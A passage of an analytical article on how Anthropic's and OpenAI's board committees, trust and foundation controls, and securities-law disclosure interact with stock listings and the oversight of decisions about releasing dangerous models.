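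Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee matters less for elections than it would at other companies, because the Trust and the founders have the votes to elect directors without the committee's support. But nominating committees usually also recommend which directors serve on the board's other committees. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has only two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If Amodei has a say in who joins or replaces them, an executive is helping to pick the people who check executives' decisions about dangerous models. The full board could reject her advice. Anthropic could also avoid the problem by letting only the directors elected by the Trust vote on that committee's membership.

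### How OpenAI is preparing

OpenAI said on 8 June that it had recently submitted a confidential draft filing and that a listing might take a while, according to AllMind. In July it appointed to its board David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the Bank of New York Mellon. Asianet Newsable reports that Vince would chair the audit committee and that a listing before the end of 2026 was still possible at the time.

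Vince's background suits the job, since a large bank deals with auditors, regulators and financial controls. His bank is also an OpenAI customer. Nasdaq's independence test would probably allow that, because it rules out a director whose company provides more than 5% of the listed company's revenue, and a single bank is unlikely to spend that much on ChatGPT. Vince's experience helps less with the hospital model, which the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would handle.

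On 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given safety concerns. This is weak evidence of caution, because OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, and the remark embarrassed a competitor that was about to list.

OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company too, because the Foundation alone appoints its directors, but it has less freedom to use the exemptions. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's agreements with the states require three committees of independent directors, one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations. An executive could not sit on OpenAI's nominating committee, as Daniela Amodei does on Anthropic's, unless the states agreed to a change.

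Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing, but OpenAI has not done so. Selling shares would not by itself cancel either set of rights, and the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to a material cut in its Class N rights.

The Foundation's powers are most at risk in the months before the sale, when bankers tell the company which terms would lower the share price. The Foundation would then have to decide whether to give up some of those powers, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board, which would be asking it to do so. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who don't, would be in the best position to object.

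A listing could also reveal what counts as a "safety and security" decision at OpenAI, which critics have been unable to find out. Companies must file their most important contracts with a prospectus, and OpenAI would find it hard to leave out one that lets a charity's committee stop a product launch. It might black out some passages, but investors would have a strong interest in knowing what the term covers.

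### Does a listing improve oversight?

Outsiders have already learned a great deal from Anthropic's listing, including the terms of the trust agreement, how the founders' special share works and how much Anthropic has promised its suppliers. The threat of lawsuits also makes some claims easier to believe. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of the delayed training run, but accepts that something was probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

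Employees gain some protection as well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shields staff of listed companies from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe is a fraud on shareholders, even if they tell only a manager. An Anthropic researcher could now use that law if they thought the company had misled investors about the hospital model's tests, but not if they only thought the release was reckless.

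Shareholder lawsuits have the same weakness when used to enforce safety. Anthropic's public statements, including Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary, now fall under the general ban on securities fraud. To win damages, shareholders would have to show that he knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The prospect of a lawsuit after a disaster gives directors a reason to be careful, but if Anthropic broke the promise with a reckless release that caused no harm and the model sold well, shareholders would have no loss to claim.

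The counterargument is that a daily share price makes caution more expensive. Anthropic's investors can't vote the founders out, and the company has about $230 billion in cash. It has indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future, so a low price would not immediately cut off its funding. Employees are more exposed to a fall in the price, because thousands of them own stock and many can sell some of it this winter. If Anthropic announced in January that it was holding back its best model for six months, they would see their shares lose value the same day.

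Share prices have reacted inconsistently to talk of slowing down. In the two days of trading after Amodei's September essay, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $600 billion in value. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that a slower pace would not mean less investment. Excitement about a new Meta product also helped. The two men may have meant this all along, but the episode shows how quickly a falling market can lead chief executives to reassure investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to the next model. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

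Investors did not use the sale to demand more power. Orders came to nearly seven times the number of shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and about half of the institutions that applied got none, even though the shares can't win a vote. This suggests that OpenAI could list with the Foundation's powers intact, as long as investors expect it to grow. It doesn't show that buyers support Anthropic's mission, or even that they have thought about it much. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), but by 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Technology shares were falling generally, and SpaceX had also dropped below its offer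 price about a month after listing.

A fall like that often attracts shareholder lawsuits. The Straits Times mentions none in its report on the fall, and the suit over catastrophic harm that Moran describes comes from advocacy groups. Anthropic has not yet had to publish a regular report, because its prospectus already covered the third quarter. For now, the gain in disclosure is easier to see than any harm from the share price, but most of that disclosure came from the one-time prospectus. The annual report will show how much Anthropic still discloses about delays and failed tests when it has no shares to sell. Once the results are out, existing shareholders will be free to sell up to 1.7 billion more shares.
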